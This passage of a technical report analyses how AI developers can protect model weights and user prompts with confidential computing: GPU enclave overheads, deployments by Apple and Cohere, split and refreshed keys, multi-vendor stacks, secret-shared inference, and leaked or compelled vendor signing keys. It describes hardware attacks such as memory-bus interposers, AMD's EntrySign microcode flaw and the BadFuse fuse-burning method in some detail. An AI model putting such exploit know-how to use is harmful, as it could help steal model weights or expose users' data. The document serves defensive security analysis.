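| Requests at once | 1,024 tokens in, 1,024 out | 8,192 tokens in, 1,024 out |
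|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

The average performance loss is about 4%. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but only two of the 14 settings reached 98%. In the worst case, a developer would need about 8% more GPUs to serve the same number of users. The extra GPUs would be expensive for a large service, but much cheaper than computing on encrypted or shared weights.

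NVIDIA attributes the loss mainly to the extra encryption and delay each time the CPU sends the GPU a piece of work, which matters more when the pieces are small. The lower losses with longer inputs fit this explanation. The increase in loss between 4 and 128 simultaneous requests with short inputs doesn't obviously fit, since more requests should mean larger pieces of work.

*Confidential LLM Inference*, the 2025 study cited earlier, found a similar loss of 4 to 8% on the H100, so NVIDIA's figures are plausible. However, NVIDIA sells the hardware and had helped tune the software for this mode. Both sides of the comparison ran in a virtual machine, so the figures exclude any overhead from the virtual machine itself. NVIDIA also measured the time to the first token but left it out of the published table, and it did not report how long the model took to load. The results do not cover a model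 spread over several servers or a Rubin rack.

### What AI developers have deployed

The best-documented large deployment protects users' data rather than weights. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it would run its most demanding AI features on Google's servers, with Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, give Google's account of the deployment and identify the GPUs as Blackwell. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

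For any component that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires attestation evidence that traces back to at least two independent vendors. An attacker with a stolen Intel attestation key could forge Intel's evidence but would still need the other vendor's. Apple also keeps an append-only, cryptographically verifiable record of all the Google Cloud hardware in the fleet, and a home-made server would not appear in it.

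Apple doesn't specify which vendors it pairs. Intel's evidence is probably paired with evidence from Google's Titan, a security chip that checks how a server starts. Google would then be both the operator and one of the two vendors. Requiring two vendors makes it harder for a fake machine to be accepted, but it doesn't protect the user's data on a genuine one. The Intel processor and the NVIDIA GPU both handle that data unencrypted, so breaking either one may be enough to expose it.

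Apple keeps its attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input, so an attacker who uses a malicious request to take over the program running the model doesn't get direct access to them. A developer could protect the wrapping key for its weights in the same way, though that program would still have access to the weights.

Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, offers a service called Model Vault Encrypted. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the service aims to hide prompts and responses from everyone involved in running it, including Cohere. The model runs in a confidential virtual machine, for example on Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, and Intel's attestation service checks that machine, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. Intel may therefore be checking its own processors, as on Google Cloud.

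Some deployments aim to protect weights. NVIDIA reports that the AI developer SpaceXAI and the server maker Dell use Blackwell's confidential mode for models that run on customers' premises. The customer has physical access to those machines, a situation that NVIDIA's threat model excludes. Red Hat, a software company, and Tinfoil, which runs private AI services, are investigating how to load encrypted weights into attested enclaves, according to Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*.

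In October 2026 NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal for developers of the most advanced models. The developer rents whole servers and controls all the software on them, without a virtual machine from the cloud company underneath. NVIDIA places the owner of the infrastructure outside the trust boundary but keeps the developer's host software and administrators inside it, so the mode is meant to protect the weights from the cloud company but not from a dishonest administrator at the developer. Sina reports that Cohere plans to add Confidential Bare Metal to its service.

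For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic aim more ambitiously to keep the weights even from the developer's own staff, starting in training. Their paper sets out principles and does not describe what Anthropic runs. RAND's conditions for its two highest levels also include protection against physical attacks. The memory-bus attacks show that current Intel and AMD enclaves lack this protection.

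The forum essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that once the weights are encrypted, stealing them requires breaking the same protections that guard users' queries. This holds only if there is no easier copy to steal. Developers normally finish training outside an enclave, which can leave unencrypted weights on the training cluster. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend destroying those weights afterwards or doing the training inside an enclave as well.

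### Separate keys and short-lived keys

A developer can limit how much a thief can decrypt with one stolen key by using a different key for each model and each large part of a model. Separate keys also help because ciphers are safe only up to a certain amount of data per key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that weights are large enough to reach such limits, especially if a developer encrypts many models with one key.

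Separate keys help most when a model runs on several servers. If a two-trillion-parameter model is split evenly across four servers, the key holders can give each server only the key to its own quarter of the weights. An attacker who installs an interposer on one server then gets only that quarter, which can't run as a model on its own but might reduce the cost of training a replacement for the rest.

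This protection fails if the attacker also extracts the server's attestation key and uses it to request the other three keys. The holders therefore need a list of approved machines and a record of which part each machine has received. A software flaw that an attacker can exploit remotely on all four servers would also expose the whole model.

Short-lived keys are less useful for weights than for messages, because the weights stay the same. A developer could encrypt the files with a new data key every week, but an attacker who had copied last week's files and later obtained last week's key would still get the model. Copying 397 GB takes less than an hour over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. New data keys help only if the attacker gets the old key before copying the old files, and the developer deletes those files before the attacker can copy them.

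Refreshing the shares of the wrapping key works better because it helps even if an attacker copied the encrypted files years earlier. The loader should also erase the data key as soon as it has decrypted the weights, so a later leak of the CPU's memory doesn't reveal it.

Restarting servers regularly also forces each machine to pass attestation again. With weekly restarts, a machine that no longer meets the holders' policy keeps the weights for at most a week. The holders have to remove old versions of the loader from their list of approved code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could otherwise start a retired version with a known flaw and have it request the key.

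### Running the model on several vendors' hardware

A developer could also serve some customers on one vendor's hardware and the rest on another's. A flaw in one design would then expose only some customers' data. But each vendor's hardware would need its own copy of the weights, so adding a vendor would give attackers another copy to steal.

In the next table, each vendor again has an independent 0.1 probability of being broken. A "stack" is a CPU vendor's enclaves together with a GPU vendor's. The last two rows assume that a second GPU vendor offers a suitable confidential mode.

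| Arrangement | One given customer's data exposed | All customers' data exposed | Complete weights exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on Intel and NVIDIA | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Half on Intel and NVIDIA, half on AMD and NVIDIA | 0.19 | 0.109 | 0.271 |
| Half on each of two stacks with no vendor in common | 0.19 | 0.036 | 0.344 |
| Every copy of the model cut in two, one part on each of those stacks | 0.344 | 0.344 | 0.036 |

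Dividing customers between stacks makes it less likely that everyone's data leaks at once, but it nearly doubles the risk to the weights if the stacks share no vendor. For a developer mainly concerned about model theft, one well-chosen stack is safer than two. A compromise is to run the most capable model on a single stack and offer only smaller models on the others.

The last row reverses the trade-off. A model's layers run in sequence, so one stack can run the first half and pass its intermediate results to the other. If each half has its own key, neither stack ever has the complete weights, and an attacker has to break both to get them, much as with a split key. However, each customer's data passes through both stacks, and the model stops if either one is down.

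Splitting the model across two stacks would also make it slower. For each token, data has to pass from the first stack to the second and then back to the first. Within one data centre, this might add well under a millisecond per token. Between operators in different cities, it could add tens of milliseconds per token, or tens of seconds over a 1,000-token answer. Placing both stacks in one building avoids most of the delay but lets the same technician reach both with an interposer.

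A developer can keep a second vendor's stack ready without exposing the weights there in advance. It stores the encrypted files on that stack, but the key holders withhold the key. If a serious flaw appears in the first stack, the holders stop releasing keys to it, the developer shuts those machines down, and the holders release the key to the second stack so it can take over. This can't recover weights that an attacker has already taken, but it lets the developer leave vulnerable hardware within minutes instead of waiting weeks for a patch.

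## CoVault and inference on secret-shared weights

When two vendors' stacks each run half of a model, each still holds its half in the clear. In secret-shared computation, or multi-party computation (MPC), the enclaves compute on shares, so none of them ever holds the plain data. CoVault, by De Viti and colleagues, does this with Intel and AMD enclaves. It analyses personal data, such as records of which phones were near each other during an epidemic, but a similar design could in principle keep a model's weights split even while the model runs.

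### How CoVault computes on shares

Each phone splits a record with XOR and encrypts one share for an Intel TDX machine and the other for an AMD SEV-SNP machine. It also attaches an authentication tag and splits the tag's key in the same way, so the two enclaves must work together to detect an altered share. Before uploading anything, the phone uses the attestations to check that the enclaves will answer only certain queries, from certain analysts, until a set date.

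To answer a query, the enclaves use a garbled circuit, which is an encrypted version of a program built from simple logic gates.

1. One enclave, the generator, picks two random 128-bit labels for every wire in the circuit. One stands for 0 and the other for 1.
2. It encrypts each gate so that a pair of input labels unlocks only the matching output label.
3. The other enclave, the evaluator, obtains one label for each input bit, without the generator learning the evaluator's bits. It then works through the gates. It can't tell whether a label stands for 0 or 1.
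4. The circuit splits the answer into two new shares. Each enclave sends one to the analyst, who combines them.

Unlike Signal's design, which combined the shares on the user's phone, CoVault never reassembles the records. Its circuit also has no branches, so its timing and memory accesses don't depend on the data, which rules out many side channels.

On its own, this protocol fails against an attacker who controls the generator, because the attacker could garble a different circuit that outputs the records themselves. CoVault therefore uses a protocol called DualEx, which runs the computation twice with the roles reversed and compares the results. A cheating generator can still learn one bit by building a circuit that gives the right answer only if some statement about the data is true, then seeing whether the results match. But a mismatch stops the query until someone has inspected the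 system, so an attacker guessing the values of random bits would on average be caught by the second guess.

| What fails | Consequence |
|---|---|
| One vendor's enclaves leak everything they hold | The attacker gets shares that look random |
| One vendor's enclaves run the attacker's code | The comparison detects wrong results, but one bit can leak |
| One vendor's enclaves go offline or lose their data | Queries stop, because both shares are necessary |
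| Both vendors' enclaves leak | The attacker gets all the records |
| The approved query code has a bug | The design assumes this doesn't happen |

### What CoVault costs

De Viti and colleagues tested CoVault on Google Cloud with up to 22 pairs of processor cores, each with one Intel core and one AMD core. They estimated larger deployments with a model that matched their measurements.

| Task | Core pairs | Time | Basis |
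|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether two groups of 10 people met within 14 days | 2 | 2.4 hours | Measured |
| Count one person's contacts in 280 million records | 272 | 10 minutes | Modelled |
| Take in all new records for a country of 80 million | 1,660 | Continuous | Modelled |
| Count one person's contacts in 14 days of that country's records | 1,074 | 24 hours | Modelled |
| The same count, without the one-bit leak | 13,000 | 24 hours | Modelled |

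The country would need about 340 machines with 16 cores each for the third and fourth tasks together. A government could afford that, but an ordinary database could probably do the 280-million-record count on one server in seconds or minutes.

The network is the main bottleneck. The enclaves exchange about 2.8 gigabits per second in each direction for every parallel computation, so De Viti and colleagues keep both vendors' machines in one data centre.

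CoVault's circuits are better suited to the sorting and comparing that make up most of a database query than to the multiplication that makes up most of a neural network's work. Garbling also expands data to 256 times its normal size in CoVault, so a 140 GB model would grow to about 36 TB. De Viti and colleagues say their design works with other kinds of MPC. For a neural network, the natural choice is arithmetic sharing, in which two random-looking numbers add up to the secret.

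### One layer of a model

A typical layer multiplies an input vector x by a matrix of weights W and then applies a nonlinear function. Suppose the developer splits the weights so that W = W₁ + W₂, and gives W₁ to an Intel enclave and W₂ to an AMD enclave. Each enclave multiplies its share by x, and the two results add up to the correct product, because W₁x + W₂x = Wx.

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, again modulo 17:

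- W has the rows (3, 5) and (2, 7).
- W₁ has the random rows (10, 1) and (15, 6).
- W₂ is the difference, with the rows (10, 4) and (4, 1).

For the input (1, 2), the Intel enclave computes (12, 10) and the AMD enclave computes (1, 6). These add up to (13, 16), which is the input multiplied by W. This step adds little overhead, since each enclave does one ordinary multiplication and they exchange only the results.

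However, it protects the weights only if no enclave sees both the input and the summed output. Otherwise, an attacker inside the Intel enclave could wait for the input (1, 0), whose output is the first column of W, and then for (0, 1), whose output is the second. If the layer takes d numbers, any d linearly independent inputs are enough. The attacker collects them as the columns of a matrix X and their outputs as the columns of Y. Since Y = WX, the weights are W = YX⁻¹.

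A model with 70 billion weights might have layers about 8,000 numbers wide. Each token of a prompt gives the layer one input, so a single long prompt could be enough to recover the layer. The attacker could do this after breaking only one vendor's enclave, without ever seeing the other share.

### Hiding the activations too

The enclaves must therefore also hold the activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, as shares. With x = x₁ + x₂, the output becomes W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + W₁x₂ + W₂x₁. Each enclave can compute one of the first two terms on its own. Each of the last two, which *MPCache* (2025) calls cross terms, combines a share from one enclave with a share from the other.

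Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, describe a standard way to compute such products. A dealer prepares random numbers a and b and their product c, and gives each enclave a share of all three. To multiply a secret weight w by a secret input x, the enclaves reveal only w − a and x − b, which look random. The product is then:

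wx = c + (w − a)b + (x − b)a + (w − a)(x − b)

Suppose w = 5, x = 3, a = 9 and b = 12, so c = 9 × 12 = 108, which is 6 modulo 17. The enclaves reveal w − a = 5 − 9, which is 13 modulo 17, and x − b = 3 − 12, which is 8. The formula gives 6 + 13 × 12 + 8 × 9 + 13 × 8 = 338, which is 15 modulo 17, the correct product. Each enclave can compute its part from its own shares of a, b and c, so neither learns w, x or the result.

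Nonlinear functions are harder because they involve comparisons, exponentials or division. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) examines 62 systems for running transformers, the type of network behind language models, on hidden data. It describes how nonlinear steps dominate encrypted inference because each takes several rounds of messages, whereas matrix multiplication dominates ordinary inference.

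The fastest systems use function secret sharing to reduce those rounds. The dealer picks a random mask r and prepares two keys for a version of the function that corrects for the mask. The enclaves reveal x + r, and each applies its own key to that number. The two results are shares of the function's value at x. The enclaves can use each mask only once, because subtracting two numbers with the same mask would reveal the difference between the secrets. They therefore need new keys for every nonlinear operation on every number in every run.

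The dealer also has to be independent. A dealer in a third vendor's enclave holds only the masks, which reveal nothing without the masked values. But an attacker who breaks the dealer and either computing enclave can remove the masks. The arrangement therefore resembles a 2-of-3 split, although preparing and running the computation requires all three vendors.

Xue and colleagues instead put a small trusted module beside the GPU in each server. The modules generate the keys locally, which avoids sending them over the network. But each module knows the masks and can read the hidden values, so an attacker needs to break only one. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the design "relocates trust to the modules". Splitting the weights therefore no longer protects them against a flaw in one vendor's hardware.

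### Memory for the shares

A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight. Secret-shared computation commonly uses 64-bit integers, which leave room for the products of fixed-point numbers. A share has to look random over that whole range, so it can't be shortened to 16 bits during the computation. At 8 bytes per weight, each share takes up 560 GB, and the two shares total 1,120 GB. Each vendor's hardware would need the memory of seven H100 GPUs just to hold its share of the weights, compared with two for the ordinary model.

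This is demanding but feasible. The one-time keys are a bigger problem. Xue and colleagues cite 256 GB of keys for one query to Llama2-7B, whose ordinary weights take up about 14 GB.

### The fastest results

The largest models in Das and colleagues' audit had 0.34 billion parameters in 2022, 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024. By July 2026, no system had run a larger ordinary model with full encryption. One system from 2025 ran a 16.4-billion-parameter model that uses only about 2.8 billion parameters for each token, and another ran a 70-billion-parameter model but encrypted only part of the computation.

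*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reports the fastest of these results for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table compares it with three earlier systems. The earlier systems' figures come from Das and colleagues.

| System | Model size | Set-up | Time | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA, 2023 | 7 billion | Three parties, 20 Gbps network | 164 s per token after the first | 2.1 GB of traffic |
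| SIGMA, 2024 | 13 billion | Two parties and a dealer, GPUs | 38 s per pass | 19 GB of traffic, 419 GB of keys |
| BumbleBee, 2025 | 7 billion | Two parties, CPUs | 832 s per token | 5.6 GB of traffic |
| FuseFSS, 2026 | 7 billion | Two parties and a dealer, GPUs | 8.9 s per 64-token pass | 134 GB of keys |
| FuseFSS, 2026 | 8 billion | Two parties and a dealer, GPUs | 10.6 s per 64-token pass | 160 GB of keys |

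The times for SIGMA and FuseFSS exclude generating and delivering the keys. Each pass processes a whole input at once and yields one new token. A system that stores its earlier results needs to process only the newest token, but the time and key size do not shrink in proportion. FuseFSS took 5.6 seconds and used 69 GB of keys for 16 tokens on the smaller model, and extending the trend down to one token gives nearly 5 seconds and about 50 GB. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would take well over an hour and use about 50 TB of keys.

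A slow network can make this much worse. Ma and colleagues tested BERT-base, a small language model, with the two parties exchanging data at about 7 GB per second, faster than most links between servers. An input of 128 tokens took 1.1 seconds. Ma and colleagues project 3.4 seconds on a fast local network and 9.9 seconds on a slower one with a 4-millisecond round trip. *Comet* (2025) reports that MPC took over an hour to generate 16 tokens with models of about 7 billion parameters at 5 gigabits per second, and that communication took up more than 90% of the time.

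These results are hard to rank, since Das and colleagues found that only one of 1,891 pairs of systems was directly comparable. Even figures for the same system differ. *From Models to Services* (2026) gives about five minutes per token for PUMA, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) gives about eight minutes for BumbleBee instead of nearly 14. The second paper also cites an overhead of less than 7% for running a workload inside an enclave, so the choice between enclaves and MPC doesn't depend on which measurement is right.

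No system in the audit has run a fully encrypted 70-billion-parameter model. Das and colleagues project that SIGMA would take about 115 seconds per token, PUMA 27 minutes and BumbleBee 2.3 hours, compared with tens of milliseconds normally. SIGMA would also need 1.4 TB of keys per pass, which would take 20 minutes to deliver over a 9.4-gigabit network. Their method's predictions for SIGMA at 13 billion parameters were within 8% of the measured results, but 70 billion is more than five times larger, so the projections are only rough estimates.

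### What the results leave unprotected

Most of this research aims to hide a user's prompt from the company running the model, and often assumes that the company can see the weights. Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public unless they state otherwise. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) keeps the prompt encrypted throughout but stores the weights unencrypted on the server. Other systems hide the weights from the user but not from the server. A developer who wants to hide the weights from every machine must secret-share them as well as the activations. This makes the linear steps slower, so FuseFSS's times are probably too low for this purpose.

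Most systems also protect only against semi-honest parties, which follow the protocol but try to learn secrets. This is true of 55 of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues examined. That protection might be enough against an interposer that only records memory traffic, because the enclave keeps running the right program. It isn't enough against an attacker who can change the enclave's memory or use a stolen attestation key to substitute their own program. For BERT-base, Xue and colleagues estimate that protecting against cheating makes their hardware design 2.7 times slower. Running MPC inside several vendors' enclaves adds less overhead, under 18% in Xu and colleagues' tests of TeeDAO.

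Fast systems also run on GPUs. If NVIDIA GPUs process both shares, one flaw in NVIDIA's confidential mode could expose the whole model, even though the CPUs come from Intel and AMD. The developer would need a second GPU vendor or would have to compute on CPUs, which is slower.

### Giving each vendor different layers

Placing different layers on different vendors' machines is much faster than secret sharing, because each machine computes normally on its own layers. But an attacker who breaks one machine gets real weights rather than secret shares. In the next table, each of two vendors' machines again has an independent 0.1 probability of being broken.

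| Arrangement | At least part of the weights exposed | All weights exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model with one vendor | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Half of the layers with each vendor | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| A share of every weight with each vendor | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The middle row also overstates how much the division protects the model, because an attacker in one half can see the other half's inputs and outputs. If the other half is a single linear layer, the attacker can solve for it as in the example above. If it has many layers with nonlinear steps between them, the attacker can't solve for it so simply, but can train a replacement on the observed inputs and outputs. Nor can a developer protect the model with less computation by secret-sharing only its most valuable linear layer, because the machines running the layers on either side would see that layer's inputs and outputs.

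Some systems divide the work by type of operation instead. *SecureInfer* (2025) divides a model between an SGX enclave and an ordinary GPU. It produced 8.4 tokens per second and took about twice as long as the GPU alone. In *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), the cloud's GPU runs all the steps that use weights, on masked inputs, and a confidential virtual machine runs the rest. This hides the user's data from the cloud and the weights from the user, but it doesn't hide the weights from the cloud, because the GPU holds all of them.

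Disguising the data by shuffling it is another shortcut, but Das and colleagues cite an attack that recovers weights from systems that do this.

### Key release or secret-shared inference

A developer who keeps weights under a split key must still trust the machine that runs the model. Secret-shared inference removes that need, but with very high overhead. The table assumes throughout that the computing enclaves and any dealer run on hardware from different vendors.

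| | Threshold key release | Secret-shared inference |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Breaking fewer than k key holders reveals nothing | Breaking one vendor reveals nothing |
| During use | Breaking the CPU enclave or the GPU exposes all the weights | Breaking one vendor reveals nothing, if the protocol also resists cheating |
| After use | The split key protects the weights again once the machine has erased them | The shares stay in place, and refreshing them makes an older stolen share useless |
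| Slowdown | About 4 to 8% on confidential GPUs | Roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times, projected for 70 billion parameters |

To refresh shared weights, one enclave adds a random matrix to its share and the other subtracts it. They can generate the matrix from a short random seed instead of sending it over the network, but each has to rewrite its whole 560 GB share.

Threshold signing, a form of secret-shared computation, already works well for small keys because a delay of a few hundred milliseconds is acceptable for many signatures. Releasing the key makes sense mainly when existing software needs the whole key.

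For small models, the choice depends on how often they run. BERT-base has about 110 million weights. A share of it takes up less than 1 GB, and an answer takes a few seconds on a fast local network. A hospital could use a classifier of that size a few hundred times a day, but each use would require about 14 GB of one-time keys, which adds up to several terabytes a day. Models with 7 or 8 billion weights might be usable for short overnight jobs but not for conversation.

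Today, running a large model at a useful speed requires releasing the key. *Confidential LLM Inference* also reports running Llama2 models of up to 70 billion parameters entirely inside Intel CPU enclaves, so a developer can avoid depending on a GPU vendor, at least for smaller workloads. The weights are still unencrypted inside that one vendor's enclave. If the developer can't accept this, dividing the layers between vendors is the most practical way to keep a single break from exposing all the weights.

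## When a vendor's signing keys leak or the vendor is compelled

All the designs so far rely on vendors' signatures to tell a genuine enclave from an imitation. An attacker could therefore pass off an imitation as genuine by stealing a signing key or exploiting a faulty signature check. A government could also order a vendor to sign an imitation.

### One machine, one processor family or the whole vendor

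An attacker who has one machine's attestation key can fake any number of enclaves. TEE.fail obtained such a key with an interposer. The fake enclaves all appear to run on the same machine, so the vendor can revoke that machine's certificate, and key holders can refuse to give any machine more than one share.

On AMD's processors, the stolen key also works for only one set of firmware versions. Shen and Qin describe how the chip derives its keys by hashing a root secret repeatedly, with fewer rounds for newer firmware. Suppose the root secret is R and there are four versions, numbered 0 to 3. Version 3 gets R, version 2 gets H(R), version 1 gets H(H(R)) and version 0 gets H(H(H(R))). Someone who breaks version 1 can compute version 0's value by hashing once more, but can't reverse the hash to get version 2's. Actual version numbers go up to 255, and firmware with that number effectively gets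 the root secret itself.

Some secrets are the same in every processor in a family. They can't sign an attestation, but they may unlock each chip's own keys or help altered firmware run. Extracting such a secret once makes every chip in that family easier to attack, though the attacker still needs access to each one.

The vendor's root key is the most valuable to an attacker. According to Asad and colleagues, AMD keeps its root key in hardware security modules and uses it only to sign an intermediate key for each processor family, which signs the certificates of individual chips. With either key, an attacker can certify chips that AMD never made. Each fake chip has its own identity, so a limit of one share per machine no longer stops the attacker from collecting several.

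The key that signs firmware is nearly as valuable. Someone who steals it still needs real chips, but can run altered firmware on any of them. On AMD, the thief could give that firmware the version number 255 and obtain the chip's root secret.

| What the attacker has | What the attacker can do | What key holders can do |
|---|---|---|
| One machine's attestation key | Invent any number of enclaves on that machine | Reject the machine |
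| A secret shared by a processor family | Break each chip of that family more easily | Reject the family |
| The firmware-signing key | Run altered firmware on any machine they control | Reject every chip that accepts the key |
| The vendor's root key | Invent any number of machines | Reject the vendor until it replaces the key |

No one has publicly reported the theft of an enclave vendor's root key.

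### A faulty signature check in AMD's processors

An attacker doesn't need the vendor's key if the processor checks signatures badly. Google's researchers found such a flaw, called EntrySign (CVE-2024-56161), in the way AMD's processors check microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out its instructions.

A signature covers a short hash of the update, so it is safe only if nobody can find a second update with the same hash. AMD computed the hash with CMAC, a function designed for two parties who share a secret key. CMAC combines each block of a message with a running value and encrypts the result.

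In a toy version, the running value starts at 0, each block is added to it, and "encrypting" x means computing 3x + 5 modulo 17. For the message (2, 7):

- 0 + 2 = 2, which encrypts to 11.
- 11 + 7 = 18, which is 1, and this encrypts to 8.

An attacker wants the first block to be 9 instead, which encrypts to 15. The next sum has to be 1 for the result to be 8 again, so the attacker picks 3 as the second block, because 15 + 3 = 18. The messages (2, 7) and (9, 3) have the same hash. The real function uses AES, but anyone who knows the AES key can make the same correction.

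Every AMD processor needed that key to check updates, so extracting it from one chip would have been enough, but the key was already public. According to Google's technical account, quoted by the security researcher Solar Designer (2025) in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, the key in an old processor was the example key from a NIST publication. AMD had used it from the first generation of Zen processors until at least the fourth. With it, the researchers could create new public keys with the same hash as AMD's, and microcode that matched a genuine AMD signature.

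Anyone with administrator rights on the host, outside the virtual machine, could load such microcode and break the secrecy and integrity of an SEV-SNP enclave. Google's demonstration made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. Google kept the demonstration harmless by having the instruction also mark the result as invalid, so correctly written software would ignore it. A malicious version could mark the 4 as valid, making keys generated from it easy to guess.

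Google reported the flaw to AMD on 25 September 2024. AMD gave its customers a fix on 17 December, and the two companies disclosed the flaw on 3 February 2025, according to the advisory that Solar Designer reproduced. The flaw's existence had already become public in January, when a computer maker's download page mentioned the patch.

The fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash function. It also updates AMD's security processor, so the new check is in place before the main processor can load a tampered update. Ubuntu warns that its package for this CVE only keeps attestation working, and that repairing the flaw requires a BIOS upgrade from the computer maker.

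Customers can tell from a machine's attestation report whether it has the fix. AMD lists a minimum SEV-SNP firmware version of 24 for Milan, its third generation of server processors, and 23 for Genoa, its fourth. A policy with a single AMD minimum of 23 would accept Milan servers without the fix, so key holders need a separate minimum for each processor generation. The report contains both the firmware version now running and the version the chip used to derive its signing key. Key holders should check the signing key's version against the minimum, because the running version can be newer.

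Google published its tools for making microcode in March 2025. In April, AMD added its fifth Zen generation to the affected products, with a fix for those servers due that month. AMD (2025) later listed another flaw, CVE-2025-0032, that could also let an administrator load malicious microcode. Someone who exploited either flaw could have taken shares from AMD machines but not from Intel or Nitro machines.

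### Secrets extracted from older chips

In August 2024, Mark Ermolov of the security company Positive Technologies announced that he had extracted two root keys from an Intel processor with SGX. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* explains that one is the basis for the processor's attestations and the other for encrypting stored enclave data. Intel (2024) replied that the attestation key was still encrypted, and that even a decrypted key would apply only to that machine.

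Intel's first objection held for 19 months, until Ermolov announced on 31 March 2026 that he had also extracted the Global Wrapping Key. According to Intel (2026), this key decrypts the key specific to each device.

An attacker still needs the encrypted key from each chip they want to impersonate. Ermolov had physical access to machines that lacked Intel's latest fixes and a recommended write protection. The wrapping key works only on Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh, which are low-power consumer chips. Intel says TDX is not affected.

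An attacker may sometimes be able to read the encrypted key without a software flaw. Chips store such keys in fuses, tiny conductors that the factory burns out to record a number, and an electron microscope can show which ones have burnt out. Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key* describes this method for the management engine, a separate subsystem in Intel's chips that also encrypts its fuses with one key per chip family. The examination destroys the chip, but someone who can decrypt the key can then impersonate the chip.

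Intel changed its attestation service to refer to a security advisory for the first affected model, but it calls this change "informational", so verifiers must largely decide for themselves which machines to reject. Gemini Lake poses no risk to key holders who accept only server processors, but a network open to any SGX machine would have to exclude it.

Researchers have taken root secrets from AMD's chips too. Shen and Qin recount how Robert Buhren and colleagues used voltage glitches in 2021 to make the security processor skip a signature check on the first three Zen generations. They then loaded their own firmware with the highest version number, which gave them the root secret. Each attack requires opening the server and yields one chip's secret. One secret may be enough if key holders accept any genuine AMD processor, including one the attacker owns.

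BadFuse, Shen and Qin's own attack, extracts the same secret from Milan chips using software alone. They first exploit a flaw in Milan's start-up code, which checks the signature on the encrypted firmware but doesn't check the decrypted result. The top-level key for this decryption is the same in every Milan chip. An attacker who has it can search for a wrong decryption key that turns the firmware's first instruction into a jump to the attacker's code. The search takes a few minutes on average.

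That code can't read the fuses that store the root secret, but it can burn them. The attacker burns the fuse for one bit, restarts the machine and checks its attestation key. The key changes if the bit was 0 and stays the same if it was already 1. After 256 restarts, the attacker knows the entire secret.

AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* dates the fix for that flaw to 2021. But the start-up code is permanent, and an attacker can reinstall the old firmware. AMD's answer is inadequate because customers can't rely on attestation to reveal the old firmware. Someone with the root secret can forge a report for any version. The safest policy is to stop giving shares to Milan machines. Shen and Qin found that newer generations also check the decrypted firmware, which blocks the first step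 of the attack.

Newer chips have also had problems. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a way for someone with physical access to run code on the security processor, and lists fixes for AMD's third, fourth and fifth generations of server chips. AMD issued the fixes even though it considers the attack outside its threat model. On Milan, the third generation, the fix did not change the start-up firmware's version number, so key holders have to check a separate field in the report that describes the state of the platform.

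### Orders to sign

A government with authority over a vendor could order it to sign firmware that copies an enclave's memory, or to certify an ordinary computer as an enclave. No such order is public, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, since a court or agency could require the vendor to keep one secret.

The best-documented precedent is the FBI's demand to Apple after the shooting in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI had one attacker's iPhone but not the passcode. iPhones run only system software that Apple has signed. On 16 February 2016, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to make and sign a special version of that software for the phone, so that the FBI could try passcodes without long delays or the risk of erasing the data. The order relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers.

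Apple refused to comply. On 28 March the government reported that it had got into the phone with outside help, and it dropped the demand, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. Another magistrate judge, in New York, had refused a month earlier to make Apple unlock a different iPhone.

One of Apple's main objections was that its engineers would have to write new software. An enclave vendor could make the same objection if ordered to produce altered firmware, but it would be harder to make if the order were for a false certificate, because that takes a single signature of a kind the vendor produces routinely.

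An order could also demand secrets that the vendor has kept. Intel says it removes all traces of a processor's root sealing key after manufacture, so it should have none to hand over. AMD, however, keeps the secrets behind the VLEK, an alternative attestation key for cloud companies that don't want to reveal which chip signed a report. Someone with a cloud company's VLEK secret could presumably sign reports that appear to come from that company's machines.

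A machine with a false certificate can obtain a secret only if it requests a share and the key holders send one.

### Limiting each vendor's shares

A policy that limits the shares per vendor also protects against a stolen root key. In a 2-of-3 split across Intel, AMD and Amazon, a thief with AMD's root key can fake any number of AMD machines but still gets only one share. Without the limit, fake AMD machines could replace two real machines as they retire, giving the thief enough shares to reconstruct the split key.

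If each of the three vendors' roots has an independent 0.01 probability of being compromised, a system that admits any attested machine without a limit exposes the key with probability 1 − 0.99³, or about 0.03, which is three times the risk of using one vendor. With the limit, an attacker needs two compromised roots, and the probability falls to about 0.0003. This calculation does not apply to legal orders if one government can compel several of the vendors.

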